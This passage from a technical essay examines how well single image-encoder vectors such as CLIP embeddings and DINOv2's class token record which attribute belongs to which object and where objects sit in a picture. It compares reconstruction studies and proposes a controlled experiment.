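| Blue cube | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Red sphere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Red cube and blue sphere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Blue cube and red sphere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 |

A classifier that reads the last number is always right. But the two scenes' vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.92, so a method that recovers the vector only approximately can easily return the wrong scene. This may have happened with the scattered flamingos.

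In CLIP, the attributes alone accounted for up to 71% of the variation, compared with 84% for whole objects. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the attribute parts from the vectors, classifiers could no longer identify the attributes but still identified the objects 85% of the time. Subtracting the object parts reduced object accuracy to 1%.

To test whether the combination part follows a rule, they then trained a small network to predict a scene's vector from a list of its contents, and tested it on objects it had never seen. Classifiers could usually identify the right colours and shapes from the predicted vectors, but they identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. In terms of the table, knowing CLIP's last number for a red cube doesn't help predict its last number for a green cube.

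This could explain unCLIP's failures. A decoder that has to learn the combination part separately for each pairing of object and attribute will do badly on pairings that are rare in its training images, even though the information is in the vector. It's only a possible explanation, because Ramesh and colleagues used a different CLIP model and much more varied pictures. The obvious test would be to train an image decoder on scenes in which every pairing is equally common, but none of these studies did this.

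A single vector can bind attributes by a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of small transformers from scratch, one for scenes and one for descriptions, and varied how many of the possible objects appeared in training. When training covered enough of them, the models identified new objects almost perfectly. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped between 30% and 40% coverage. The successful models' vectors fitted a formula that multiplies attributes as well as adding them. The invented code also multiplies attributes. If red and cube count as 1 and blue and sphere as −1, multiplying colour by shape and scaling the result by 0.2 gives the last column of the table for all four objects. Most of these models received scenes as lists of symbols, but versions trained on pixels behaved similarly. Fitted to CLIP and DINOv2, the same formula recovered the attributes but hardly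 ever the objects.

All of this concerns which attribute goes with which object, mostly in scenes of two objects. It doesn't show how precisely the vector records the objects' positions.

### Teaching one vector to keep the layout

The best evidence on how well a single vector preserves position in an image comes from Gui, Schusterbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Self-Supervised Representations as a Latent Space for Efficient Generation*. They used a generator to reconstruct images from DINOv2's class token alone, a vector of 768 numbers. With DINOv2 frozen, the reconstructions were poor. They became faithful to the originals, including much of their layout, when training could change the class token's starting values and nothing else in DINOv2.

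This changes only 768 numbers in a network of about 87 million weights, but it has a large effect because the token's current values determine which patches it takes information from through attention, and what kind of information it takes. With new starting values, it collects different information. The patch codes already contained the layout, but the original class token didn't collect it.

The method, RepTok, reached an rFID of 1.85 and a PSNR of 14.9 decibels, compared with 3.20 and 9.3 for RCG, an earlier method that leaves its summary vector unchanged. RCG's pictures looked realistic, but their pixel error was about as large as that of unrelated photographs. RepTok's PSNR is much better, but only about two decibels above that of the flat picture. Its generator draws sharp images, so a small shift in a large object lowers PSNR a lot, and PSNR doesn't measure how far things moved. When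 Gui and colleagues blended the vectors of two photographs, objects changed smoothly in size, shape and orientation, which suggests that the vector describes their geometry as well as what they are.

A penalty kept the new vector close to the original class token so that another model could easily learn to generate such vectors, but it reduced accuracy. With an encoder that started from random weights instead, a single vector reached 19.6 decibels. Drexlin and colleagues' decoder got 19.5 from all 256 of DINOv2's patch codes. The decoders and test procedures differ, but by this measure 768 numbers can apparently hold as much of the picture as a grid of 196,608 from a frozen encoder.

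### What a fair comparison would hold constant

The codes in these experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Code | Grid? | Numbers | Was the code trained for reconstruction? | rFID | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | Yes | 4,096 | Yes | 0.62 | Kept |
| DINOv2 patches (Zheng and colleagues) | Yes | 196,608 | No | 0.49 | Kept |
| FlatDINO (Calvo-González and Fleuret) | No | 4,096 | Yes, to recover patch codes | 0.77 | Kept |
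| DINOv2 class token, adapted (Gui and colleagues) | No | 768 | Only its starting values | 1.85 | Largely kept |
| DINOv2 registers (Drexlin and colleagues) | No | 3,072 | No | not given | Mostly lost |

FlatDINO and SD-VAE use the same number of values and score fairly close to each other, although only SD-VAE arranges its values in a grid. Training seems to matter more than the grid. Both codes without a grid that kept the layout had some training that rewarded keeping it, while the registers had none. DINOv2's patch codes, which form a grid, kept the layout without any such reward. I think the real advantage of a grid is that the order of the codes records the arrangement even when training doesn't reward keeping it.

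The evidence for this is still indirect, because no two rows differ in only one respect. A direct comparison would make two codes of the same size from one frozen encoder, such as the 768 numbers of the class token and the 256 patch codes reduced to three numbers each. It would then train a decoder of the same design on each code, with the same photographs and for the same time. Matching the decoders matters because, in Zheng and colleagues' tests, a larger decoder improved the score for the same DINOv2 codes from 0.58 to 0.49, which is more than the difference between DINOv2 and SigLIP2.

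The photographs would have to include unusual layouts, so that a decoder couldn't score well by putting objects in their usual places. The score would have to compare each reconstruction with its original, which rFID doesn't do. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* makes this comparison using the similarity of their CLIP or SigLIP2 vectors, but a CLIP vector may change little when two objects swap colours.

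Even then, better reconstructions from the patch codes wouldn't prove that their order was responsible, because each code may also contain its own position. DINOv2 adds a position signal to every patch at the start, and some of it may remain in the final codes. One could check by giving the decoder the 256 codes in random order. If the pictures lost their layout, the decoder had been relying on the order. If they didn't, the decoder might be using position information in each code, or it might be working out the arrangement by matching neighbours, as the transformer trained by Zhai and colleagues did with patches of pixels. Training a classifier to predict the position of a single patch code, with no neighbours to compare, would distinguish between these two explanations.
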